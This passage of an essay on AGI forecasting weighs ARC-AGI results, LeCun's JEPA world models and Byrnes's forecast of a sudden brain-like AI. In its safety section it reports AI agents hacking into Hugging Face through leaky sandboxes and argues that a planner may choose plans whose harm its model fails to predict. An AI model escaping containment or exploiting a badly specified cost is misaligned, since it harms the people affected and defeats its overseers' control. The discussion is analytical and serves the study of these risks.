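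Chollet has accepted both. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his rule that a setup is fair if it uses general settings available to every customer, and unfair if someone made it for the test or put knowledge of the test into it. This rule is sensible. When researchers at Duke University built software around Claude Opus 4.6 for a few of the public games, the model's score rose from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at zero on another game that they had not seen while building the software. The high score reflected the researchers' understanding of the game more than the model's.

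### Fewer moves than people

The number of moves is the result most directly relevant to Chollet's definition. Before the launch, ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and paid them to play for 90 minutes at a centre in San Francisco. They got no instructions. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize used a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt.

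ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with the median person on each level. In the provider's setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so the typical member of the public did worse than the median shows. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

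Once leading models figure out how a game works, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had predicted that efficiency would remain "a dividing line between humans and AI", because even a model that solved a game would need much more exploration to do it. Programs that try one combination after another still need that extra exploration.

Still, counting moves measures only part of efficiency. It leaves out everything the model learned before the game began, and prior learning is where a person and a language model differ most. It also leaves out money. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Astra needed less experience of these games than people did to learn them, which is an important part of Chollet's standard, but the comparison can't show that it learns more efficiently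 overall.

ARC Prize did not treat the result as proof of AGI, and had said before anyone came close to a full score that even a full score would not be proof. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports Chollet's argument at the launch that a true AGI would have to be able to solve the games because ordinary people can. By that argument, solving the games is necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

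### Did the tests ever mark a limit?

A sceptic could argue that the early scores never meant much. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and current models can't, so models are bound to score near the bottom on each version at first. Models also caught up faster each time. It took five years for a model to do well on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 was "effectively saturated" within about a year, in The Decoder's judgement, and ARC-AGI-3 within six months. On this view, Chollet repeatedly mistook what language models could not do yet for what they could not do at all.

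Part of Chollet's claim has held up, however. He said that making models bigger and training them on more text would help very little, and that seems to have been right. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was vastly larger than the models of 2019, yet it scored only about 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that even the newest models of March 2026 still did poorly on the same puzzles if they had to answer without reasoning first. *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) describes this as a plateau of large-scale pre-training "on true generalization".

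A new method changed the scores. Reasoning models such as o3 write out a line of thought, check it and revise it before they answer. In Chollet's terms, the model now writes a program for the task in ordinary language instead of retrieving one. He had therefore identified the missing ability, but he was wrong to assume that language models could not acquire it. Other ways of adapting to each puzzle also worked. In 2024 a competition entry scored 53.5 per cent by continuing to train a network on each puzzle's examples during the test.

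On ARC-AGI-1, a change of method made the earlier trend useless for forecasting. OpenAI's models gained five percentage points between 2020 and 2024. At that rate they would have reached 75.7 per cent in about 2080, but o3 reached it before the end of 2024. (The effect on broader measures was less dramatic and needs its own evidence.) According to the popular argument, a forecaster who learned that the existing method would fail should have expected the goal to be further off. The method did fail, but the goal was only months away because the same companies had already found another method that built on their existing models.

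The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain in this way. OpenAI credits Astra to "years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning, and post-training", according to Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). None of these methods was new, but the model's behaviour impressed ARC Prize. Astra described each game in its own compact notation, recording objects' positions, the rules and its next moves. When it could also run code, it wrote separate programs to navigate a maze, fight guards and predict patrol routes, then checked the predictions against what happened.

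That is close to the program-writing system Chollet had proposed, but it has no separate search component and no growing library, since Astra made new tools for each game. One could reasonably call this a new paradigm, as Marcus does with Claude Code. For forecasting, though, it was an absorbed shift, because it arrived in an existing developer's next product and ARC Prize could measure it with the same games.

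### How narrow is the skill?

A stronger objection is that a system can master these puzzles without being generally intelligent, since some very limited systems have done well on them. In 2020, when GPT-3 scored zero, the winner of the first competition scored about 20 per cent with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with only seven million weights that scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. It beat GPT-4.5 on the first and o3 on the second, though it can't do anything else that those models can.

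Success on one version is also a surprisingly weak predictor of success on the next. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. If the grid puzzles measured a general ability to cope with novelty, the model should have done better at the games. The scoring rules and the limits on memory may explain some of the drop, but probably not nearly all of it.

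A developer can also prepare a model for the test by having it invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions. After enough of this, few of the private puzzles will be truly new to it. Chollet and colleagues believe something like this happened with the first two versions, by accident or on purpose. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours by the numbers ARC-AGI uses for them, though nobody had told it which test it was taking or what the numbers meant. The researchers could not tell how much this familiarity had helped.

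ARC Prize designed the third version with this in mind. It published only 25 of the games, made the private ones harder and gave them largely different rules. Models therefore can't memorise the answers, but a company could still train one on thousands of games in the same style. In February 2026, before the launch, Chollet warned that scores would "go up fast" if large companies aimed at the test directly. Astra's score counts against the claim by Chollet and colleagues that models reason well only in fields they already know, but only if the games were unfamiliar to Astra, meaning that OpenAI had not trained it on close imitations.

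GPT-6 Astra was a better model than GPT-5.6 Sol by most accounts, but its scores on broader tests did not rise nearly as much as its score on these games. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both models 61 on its general index, although Astra was much more efficient at programming. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 to Sol's 162 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

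ARC Prize itself calls the games "tightly bounded". A given move always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. Few jobs are like this. An employee often has to decide what is worth doing, and may not find out for months whether it was.

So the tests measure something real but much narrower than general intelligence, and the scores should change a sceptic's forecast somewhat. In the two-branch forecast above, p is the chance that the present approach suffices for AGI. Suppose a forecaster thinks a result like Astra's was twice as likely if the present approach suffices as if it doesn't. The odds then double, which raises p from 0.4 to 0.57, or from 0.1 to 0.18 for the firmer sceptic. Someone who suspects heavy practice would use a ratio closer to one and raise p less. Anyone who had cited the low scores as evidence against language models would find it hard to justify leaving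 p unchanged.

### Chollet's forecasts

Chollet has changed his position. According to Semafor, he said in April 2026, after the launch of ARC-AGI-3, that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. He said this before scores rose, so he could not easily have dismissed the rise afterwards, and he did not try to.

He had expected a leading model to master the games in about a year, "though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted". When Astra did it in six months, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated and would surprise many people. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also brought forward his forecast for AGI, but the words usually quoted to support this are about the games and give no date for AGI. The six-month error in his forecast for the games is also weak evidence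 about an event several years away, especially since he had said that deliberate training could lead a model to master them sooner.

Although he is one of the best-known critics of scaling, he based his AGI forecasts of August 2025 and March 2026 partly on extrapolating current progress. Yet in January 2026 he and his colleagues still wrote that AGI would need new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. The two positions are compatible if new ideas keep arriving at a fairly steady rate and existing developers keep adopting them. In that case the trend already includes the effect of past ideas, and anyone who extends it is assuming there will be more.

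His tests would also remain usable after a change of paradigm. ARC Prize has given the same kinds of puzzle to people, brute-force programs, tiny networks and language models, and it could give them unchanged to a system from Ndea or one built around a learned world model. We could infer little from the old trend about how fast such a system would improve, but we could compare its scores with those of language models from the first day.

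ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and self-improving AI, neither of which seems suited to a 90-minute test for untrained people. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. If ARC Prize turned to expert work because it had run out of easy tasks, that would be a better sign of AGI than any score so far. The opposite evidence would be another set of simple games that most people could solve but that language models, with their memory intact, kept failing for years. If a different kind of system then learned to play them, Chollet would have found the limit he was looking for in 2019.

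## Yann LeCun's world models and AMI Labs

The ARC-AGI games take place on a small grid where the same move always has the same effect. Yann LeCun thinks the hard part of intelligence is coping with the physical world, which is continuous, noisy and only partly predictable. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that he left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and has since raised $1.03 billion for AMI Labs, which wants to build a different kind of AI. Scores in programming or mathematics would be poor evidence about its progress. But its approach runs on the same chips as language models, and the best evidence that it improves with more computing power comes from Meta, which also builds language models.

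### The case against learning from text

LeCun told a computer-vision conference in September 2026 that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence, however well the models do at mathematics and programming. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese transcript of the talk, includes his comparison between a language model's training text and what a small child sees. He puts the public text on the internet at about 20 trillion words, or 30 trillion tokens of two to three bytes each:

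3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

One person would need about 400,000 years to read it all. A child's eyes, meanwhile, send signals to the brain through about two million nerve fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds:

2 × 10⁶ bytes per second × 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

(The transcript has 60,000 waking hours, which must be a slip, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours.)

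So a four-year-old has taken in about as much data as the largest language models. LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but he infers too much from it. The byte count includes a lot of repetition, since most of what reaches the eye is the same as a moment before, whereas people write down mainly what they think is worth recording. Children born blind miss nearly all of this visual data and still develop ordinary human intelligence. LeCun could reply that they learn from touch and movement instead, but that would mean children don't need the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data to develop it.

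His argument about the kind of data is better. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because the set of tokens is finite. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and much of any frame is unpredictable. If a camera films the corner of a room, the next frame depends on whether someone is about to walk in or the light is about to change, which the current frame doesn't show. A network that has to get every pixel right uses much of its capacity on details it cannot predict. LeCun worked on this problem for years, and admitted in an interview with the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that learning by prediction had turned out to be "much harder" from video than from text.

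He also points out that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher the first time anyone asks, but no robot can. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Companies have billions of hours of driving data, yet nobody has built a "level 5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere without human help. LeCun attributes the difference to the teenager's 17 years of earlier experience. He argues that people first learn how the world works, mostly by watching, and then need little practice at any particular task. He measures intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn, which is close to Chollet's definition.

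LeCun does make an exception for mathematics and software development, where language models are strong. At a press conference in Seoul on 12 October, he said that outside these fields AI merely reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated (박 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean). That is a large exception, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month later made it look larger. The lack of a household robot shows that present methods haven't solved that problem, but a critic in 2020 could have said the same about research mathematics. LeCun's own approach hasn't produced such a robot either.

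### How a JEPA learns and plans

LeCun defines a world model as a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). This definition doesn't specify how to build one. In 2022, LeCun proposed his own design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding, or encoding, is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent an image or some other input. Training a JEPA involves repeating four steps.

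1. An encoder turns the current observation, such as a camera image, into an encoding.
2. A predictor takes that encoding and an action, and predicts the encoding of the next observation.
3. The encoder turns the actual next observation into an encoding as well.
4. The training procedure adjusts both networks so that the prediction would have been closer to the actual encoding.

These steps have a trivial solution. If the encoder gives every image the same encoding, the predictor is always right and the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and they prevent it by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) writes the whole as, in slightly simplified notation,

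loss = ‖P(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

where o is an observation, a an action, E the encoder and P the predictor. The first term is the prediction error. R(E) is large when the encodings bunch together, and λ sets how much that counts. Another remedy is to train the encoder beforehand and then leave it unchanged, so that it can't collapse while the predictor learns.

Once trained, the system can plan. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. Someone gives it a photograph of the cup on the shelf, and the encoder turns this into a goal encoding. The planner then generates many random sequences of actions, and the predictor predicts the result of each, feeding its own predictions back in for the later steps. The planner measures the distance between each sequence's final predicted encoding and the goal encoding. It keeps the sequences with the smallest distances, tries variations on them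 and repeats this a few times. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the scene again and makes a new plan.

Language models are trained to predict the next token, and video generators to produce realistic pixels. A JEPA doesn't have to generate pixels, so its encodings can leave out unpredictable details, such as the flutter of leaves behind a car. Skipping pixel generation also saves time. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, gives about 16 seconds per action for a robot planning with a JEPA and about four minutes for a robot using a model that generates pixels under similar conditions.

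The drawback is that the planner can't use anything the encoder has discarded, and which details are useless depends on the task. A robot can unplug a lamp without knowing the colours of its wires, but it needs to know them to rewire the lamp.

LeCun thinks language models lack this kind of search. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, LeCun calls chain-of-thought, the written reasoning of models such as o3, a "very, very inefficient way" of getting a token predictor to approximate reasoning. Chain-of-thought may well be inefficient, but it still lets a model try out an idea before acting on it, and the inefficiency matters less as computing gets cheaper.

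### What the experiments found

In June 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, its researchers published V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video. *World Models* (2026), another survey, reports that V-JEPA 2 correctly identified the movement in 77.3 per cent of short clips. When it had to predict what someone in a kitchen would do next, the right action was among its five best guesses 39.7 per cent of the time, a record.

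The researchers then trained a version that accounts for actions, using less than 62 hours of robot video. It used robot arms to pick up and move objects in two laboratories it had no data from, without training for the specific task. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) notes that people supplied the subgoals, so the system did not have to work out the steps itself.

V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of internet video, about 60 times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake. The video isn't equivalent to a child's experience, because it jumps from scene to scene and the viewer can't affect it. But a shortage of visual data alone can't explain the gap between V-JEPA 2 and a small child.

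*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) describes a small world model with 15 million weights that trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pre-trained networks and did about as well on a range of simple control tasks. Its method of preventing collapse has one setting to tune, while the only comparable method had six. Earlier JEPAs were fragile to train, so this simpler training makes the approach much easier for other researchers to try.

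The most informative result for a forecaster came out on 8 October 2026. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, a project at Meta, trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. To test a predictor, they gave it a starting view and a recorded series of actions, had it predict nine steps ahead, and measured how far its predicted encodings were from the real ones. They found that the error L depends on the computing power C used in training:

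L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

E is a floor that no amount of computing removes, and A, α and γ are constants the researchers estimated from the data. They fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion weights, then checked it against models of 4 and 8 billion. On data from a real robot, the curve was off by 0.0006, compared with 0.002 for an ordinary power law. This is the first JEPA scaling law that researchers have checked in this way.

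The law is less encouraging for LeCun about the gains from further computing. With the fitted values for the real robot, raising computing from 10²⁰ to 10²² operations cuts the error above the floor from about 0.07 to about 0.02. The floor itself is about 0.22, so further computing could remove very little of the remaining error. Zholus and colleagues therefore describe the system as close to saturation with its present data and training.

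However, training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two lowered the floor. Larger models often did no better than small ones at reaching around an obstacle after two-step training, but they clearly did better after ten-step training. So the present limit may come from the training recipe or the data rather than from JEPA itself.

New abilities also appeared in a regular order. In simulation, the models learned to move the arm to a target at around 10²⁰ training operations, to carry an object at 3 × 10²⁰, and to get around an obstacle between 10²¹ and 10²². They began to push objects towards a target at about 10²². The largest run used just under 10²³ operations, about a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so there is plenty of room to scale up if there is enough data.

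The researchers also tried the models on a real robot arm, with a photograph of the finished task as the goal. For context, they tested π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, two robot models that build on language models and take written instructions. The table gives success rates.

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
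| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | Image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Image | 67% | 50% | 27% |

RoboJEPA was much better at grasping and lifting, but the language-based models were better at the hardest task. Zholus and colleagues warn that the scores aren't directly comparable, because the models were trained differently and received their goals in different forms. They suspect the language-based models failed at lifting because "lift" is rare in their training data. If so, that supports LeCun's complaint that such systems do well only at what they have practised. But a robot that moves an object to the right place about a quarter of the time is still far from being able to load a dishwasher.

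### AMI Labs and LeCun's forecasts

AMI stands for Advanced Machine Intelligence, a name LeCun prefers to AGI because he thinks human intelligence is too specialised to count as general. The company aims to build systems that understand the real world, remember, reason and plan. In March 2026 it announced a $1.03 billion seed round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Tech Times reports that this was the largest seed round for a European start-up. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the health-AI company Nabla, runs AMI Labs from Paris. In June it had about a dozen staff and no product.

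It had announced none by September, when its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase". ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) adds that AMI Labs has looked into manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. The main experiments so far come from Meta and universities, so they are evidence for the architecture and not for the company. Tech Times also describes two papers from LeCun's circle in May, one with a mathematical proof about JEPA and one with a benchmark on which current world models were brittle.

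LeCun doesn't expect quick success. At Brown University in April, he said that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. In the two-branch forecast above, his p is therefore near zero, and so is his G for any date before about 2031. His separate reason for the low G is that for 70 years AI has proved harder than researchers expected. That makes his argument better than the popular one, which goes straight from "AGI needs a new paradigm" to "AGI is far off". The 70-year record is still only a rough guide, since some recent results came sooner than even specialists expected, including the ARC-AGI-3 scores that surprised Chollet.

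LeCun expects opinion to change sooner. In a May podcast, summarised by the Lifeboat Foundation, he predicted that the industry would recognise the paradigm shift by early 2027. In his September talk, he advised researchers to abandon generative models, stop working on language models and turn to joint embeddings.

### Who else has a world model?

The prediction about early 2027 will be hard to judge, partly because so many companies already say they are building world models. Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs is one of them, calls it one of "the most overloaded terms in AI", and LeCun himself says it is becoming a buzzword, according to O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*. 雷峰网 distinguishes four groups:

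- Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Genie, whose developers hope that a network will pick up physics by learning to produce convincing frames.
- World Labs, which generates three-dimensional scenes that people can explore.
- Nvidia, which builds simulators where robots can practise.
- LeCun and others who work on JEPA.

If "AGI needs a world model" covers all four, it challenges today's leading developers much less, because some of them already work on the first. The claim could undermine their trends as evidence only in LeCun's narrower sense, that the system must predict encodings rather than pixels or tokens.

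Defenders of language models go further and say that their systems already contain world models. They have a good case under LeCun's general definition. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a language model predicts what a web page will show after a click, or what will happen next in a text-based simulation. The paper's own system uses a language model to predict the results of AI experiments. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games and checked its predictions against what happened. LeCun was too sweeping when he said at Brown that almost no present agents can predict the outcome of their actions.

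His narrower complaint is better supported. Web pages, programs and grid games change in discrete steps, and a few sentences can describe the result, but nobody can describe in words exactly how a wet cloth will fold. Many language models now train on images and video as well as text, which reduces this problem, but the robot results suggest it remains.

One experiment suggests that the training method matters even without video. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) tested whether networks trained only on text arrange things the same way as networks trained only on images. For each item, the researchers compared its ten nearest neighbours in the two networks. A text JEPA with 109 million weights scored 0.184 for agreement with one image network. A next-token model trained on the same texts scored 0.111, and language models with up to 72 billion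 weights also scored lower than the JEPA.

So networks can learn something about the visible world from text alone, and a JEPA can learn more than a next-token model. But the texts described web images, which favours a comparison with vision, and the score measures resemblance, not ability. A JEPA trained on badly chosen pairs of inputs scored only 0.088, worse than the next-token model.

### Which trends would help LeCun's programme

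Trends in chips would remain almost entirely relevant. RoboJEPA trains on the same kind of hardware as a language model, and it also needs a lot of that hardware when it runs, because the planner simulates thousands of steps. Even with several chips working in parallel, the 8-billion-weight model takes a few seconds to produce a plan, so cheaper computing would make such robots faster as well as better.

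LeCun says investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into the belief that language models will reach human level. AMI Labs has raised perhaps half a per cent of that at most. If those investors changed their minds, money could move to his approach quickly, and G could rise faster than his five-year remark suggests. But they might instead lose interest in AI altogether, which would slow his programme too.

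LeCun estimates that people upload 15,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes, about as much as a four-year-old has seen in their life (TeamDay, *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*). But those videos don't include the commands that would make a robot arm do the same things. Only 6,692 hours of RoboJEPA's data, from 23 public collections, came with actions. V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot data after learning from ordinary video, which suggests a way around this shortage. The trend to watch is therefore how much robot data a system needs after learning from video, which few forecasters track.

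More text would probably help least, and METR's time horizons for software tasks wouldn't measure LeCun's systems. Still, a useful household robot has to understand a request such as "clear the table but leave the candles", because users won't want to supply a photograph of the result each time. The most likely product combines a language model that interprets the request with a world model that works out the movements. Researchers have already started to combine the two. Meta's team connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos, and the full title of *JEPA-VLA* (2026) states that language-based robot models need this kind of video encoding. If such hybrids prevail, LeCun will have been right about what was missing, and his paradigm will be an absorbed shift.

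### Safe by design?

LeCun also claims that his systems would be safer. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he said that they would be "controllable and safe by design", whereas language models depend on fine-tuning. The idea follows from the way a JEPA plans. The planner does nothing except look for actions with a low cost, so developers can add further costs for results they want to avoid:

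total cost = distance from the goal + penalty for harmful results

If the penalty is high enough, the planner will reject any plan that it predicts will do harm, whatever the user asks for. Fine-tuning a language model only makes harmful answers less likely. In theory, the penalty has an advantage over fine-tuning because developers can read and change the rule.

But someone has to write the penalty. A photograph can show a cup on a shelf, but it can't show that nobody will be hurt, and a network trained to recognise harm could make mistakes like any other. The guarantee also applies only to predicted results. With RoboJEPA's smaller models, the robot often opened its gripper by accident and dropped what it was carrying. A planner that compares thousands of plans may tend to choose those whose harm the world model has failed to predict, because they receive a low penalty.

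LeCun's explanation of recent accidents supports this objection. After OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he said that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A planner that minimises a badly written cost function would also be doing exactly what its developers asked. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, remain deeply concerned about AI's risks.

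LeCun's statements about the safety of language models are not entirely consistent. He called them "intrinsically unsafe" in the May podcast, but said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers and that AI taking over the world is science fiction. He could hold both views if he thinks fine-tuning is unreliable but present models are too weak for that to matter much. The safety by design he proposes has not yet been shown in a working system, and how much of today's safety research would apply to such a system is a separate question.

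### What would count for or against him

LeCun's own examples are clearing the table and loading the dishwasher. His view would gain strong support if a robot with a JEPA did both in homes it had never seen, without training for that job, while language-based robots with similar amounts of data and computing kept failing. If a language-based robot did it first, he would lose his best example. If a robot that combined the two approaches succeeded, both sides could claim some support, much as they can with Claude Code in Marcus's case.

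Evidence could come sooner from a larger RoboJEPA. If more video and longer training keep lowering the error floor, and the robot's success rate at pick and place rises well above 27 per cent, the approach will have its own trend for forecasters to extend. If the floor stayed where it is after a tenfold increase in data, that would seriously weaken LeCun's position. If robots built this way improved quickly while better language models brought language-based robots little or no progress, that would be a sign of a paradigm break.

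## Steven Byrnes's forecast of brain-like AI

RoboJEPA has a scaling curve that forecasters can extend. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects a successor to language models that will offer them nothing of the kind until it is almost finished. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, forecasts that a small group will find a learning algorithm like the brain's and that it will need about as much hardware as a keen video-game player owns. He expects it to go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in two years at most. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap of this sort.)

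Byrnes's forecast is the best case for thinking that present trends mislead, because it explains why the successor to today's AI would not appear in the trend data. He still holds the view. In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December 2026, he writes that his main concern has been the same since 2019, when he blogged about AGI as a hobby.

### From the cortex to an undiscovered algorithm

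Byrnes sets a high bar for AGI. It should be able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, as groups of people can do on their own. He believes language models will never manage this, whatever data, tools or extra training they get, so his p in the two-branch forecast above is close to zero. He does not defend this belief in the essay, where he argues about what will succeed instead.

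1. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and learns from experience.
2. This one design has hardly changed since people lived on the African savannah, yet it produced farming, science, computers and spaceflight. Evolution can't have prepared it for each of these separately.
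3. So a general learning algorithm exists that can do all this. It must be fairly simple, because only about 25,000 genes specify the brain and the whole of the rest of the body.
4. Nobody knows how it works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about the layers, and the simulations based on them are toys. With a correct and complete theory, someone could build a simulation that sees, talks and does science.

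The argument proves that some physical system can do these things, since people do them, but not that language models lack the essential part. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If Millidge is right, the missing pieces may be elsewhere in the brain, and AGI could be a language model with a few additions. Byrnes doubts this because AI researchers already know about the other pieces, such as Sutton's temporal-difference learning, and use them where they help.

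The second step also attributes the work of billions of brains to one. People had modern brains for most of their history without farming or writing, and each generation started from what the last one taught it. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new human data. He thinks the models would not build one science on top of another, which people did without outside help. Nobody can run this experiment, but his reason for expecting the models to fail is also his main reason for thinking that language models have a limit.

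### Does imitation have a ceiling?

Byrnes describes pre-training as imitative learning, because the model's prediction of what a person would write becomes its own output. He says people don't learn this way. If Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she asks what he means rather than starting to say it herself. Byrnes concludes that training on human text quickly brings a model up to what people already know, and that it is then unclear how to make it much better.

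The models in the box could try to learn from their own output, but simply training on samples of it adds no knowledge. Suppose a model gives one word a 70 per cent chance of coming next and another word 30 per cent. A large sample of its output will contain the two words in the ratio 70 to 30, so training on that sample changes nothing. If the sampling favours the more likely word, each round of training makes the model more certain, until it always picks that word. Letting the model think at length and training it only on its conclusions would be better, but Byrnes expects some conclusions to be wrong and to lead to further mistakes.

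This worry is much weaker where something outside the model can check the conclusions, such as a proof checker, a running program or an experiment. Reinforcement learning uses exactly these checks, so it might take models past the ceiling. Byrnes replied in the summer of 2026 that it still accounts for a small part of what models can do. A long attempt at a problem yields a single verdict, right or wrong, whereas human text corrects the model at every token. He gives an invented example. An untrained network has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of solving some problem, pre-training raises this to one in 1,000, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90 per cent. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, then

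pre-training: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

reinforcement learning: log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

The calculation is right, but bits are a poor measure of usefulness. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, the model will solve it 36 per cent of the time. Byrnes accepts this, but he doesn't count the result as a new kind of solution, because the model could already take every step. For a forecaster of what AI can do, that improvement matters more than whether the steps are new.

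Mathematics provides the clearest evidence. Fortune (2026) describes a run of open problems that AI has settled, including an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős that an OpenAI model disproved in May. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it made progress on a related problem. Three months later Alpöge and Claude had the proof. Because this proof was not part of existing human knowledge, the ceiling is higher than Byrnes put it in 2025, at least in mathematics.

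By August 2026 Byrnes was defending a narrower claim, that language models showed no sign of developing large new systems of concepts. He argued that mathematicians could understand a result like the Erdős one quickly because it used concepts they already had, whereas they took some 200 years to develop number theory into the Langlands programme, a web of ideas that takes a newcomer years to learn. He does think reinforcement learning can achieve something on that scale. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, overtook centuries of human knowledge of chess and go in no more than 72 hours of training. His claim about language models was a reasonable reading of the results up to August, but the Riemann proof came later. If mathematicians find concepts in it that take years to absorb, the narrower claim will also be hard to defend.

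### Why the trends would give no warning

Byrnes guesses that training brain-like AI to adult human level would take a thousandth of the computing power developers were using on language models in 2022. His reference is GPT-4, which needed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so brain-like AI would need about 2 × 10²². That is a fifteenth of one commenter's rough figure for the computing a human brain does in a lifetime. Training might take many months on a single consumer graphics card. Ten H100s, common data-centre chips that can each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take 23 days at full speed, close to the couple of weeks Byrnes expects. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could afford that, compared with about five companies that can train a leading language model.

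He also expects that once the new method does anything impressive, it will take only zero to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence (AI that works things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field). By his reading, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, puts the same research at millions of person-years.

Language models look clever early on because they imitate human text. The brain-like AI that Byrnes forecasts would instead learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, so it would look useless for a long time. People would take notice only when it could do intellectual work that language models can't, and he thinks it would need nearly all its parts to get that far. After that, its developers could make it superhuman by running it faster, enlarging it and letting many copies work together. He doesn't rule out a single training run taking it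 from obscurity to superintelligence within a week.

METR's time horizons and the ARC-AGI scores would therefore keep measuring language models until it was too late. Parts of the new algorithm wouldn't show up as improvements to existing products either. Byrnes compares them to the heat tiles on a spacecraft, which are real progress towards space travel but don't help anyone build a better aeroplane. The new method's early results wouldn't help forecasters, because they would be poor until shortly before the end of its development.

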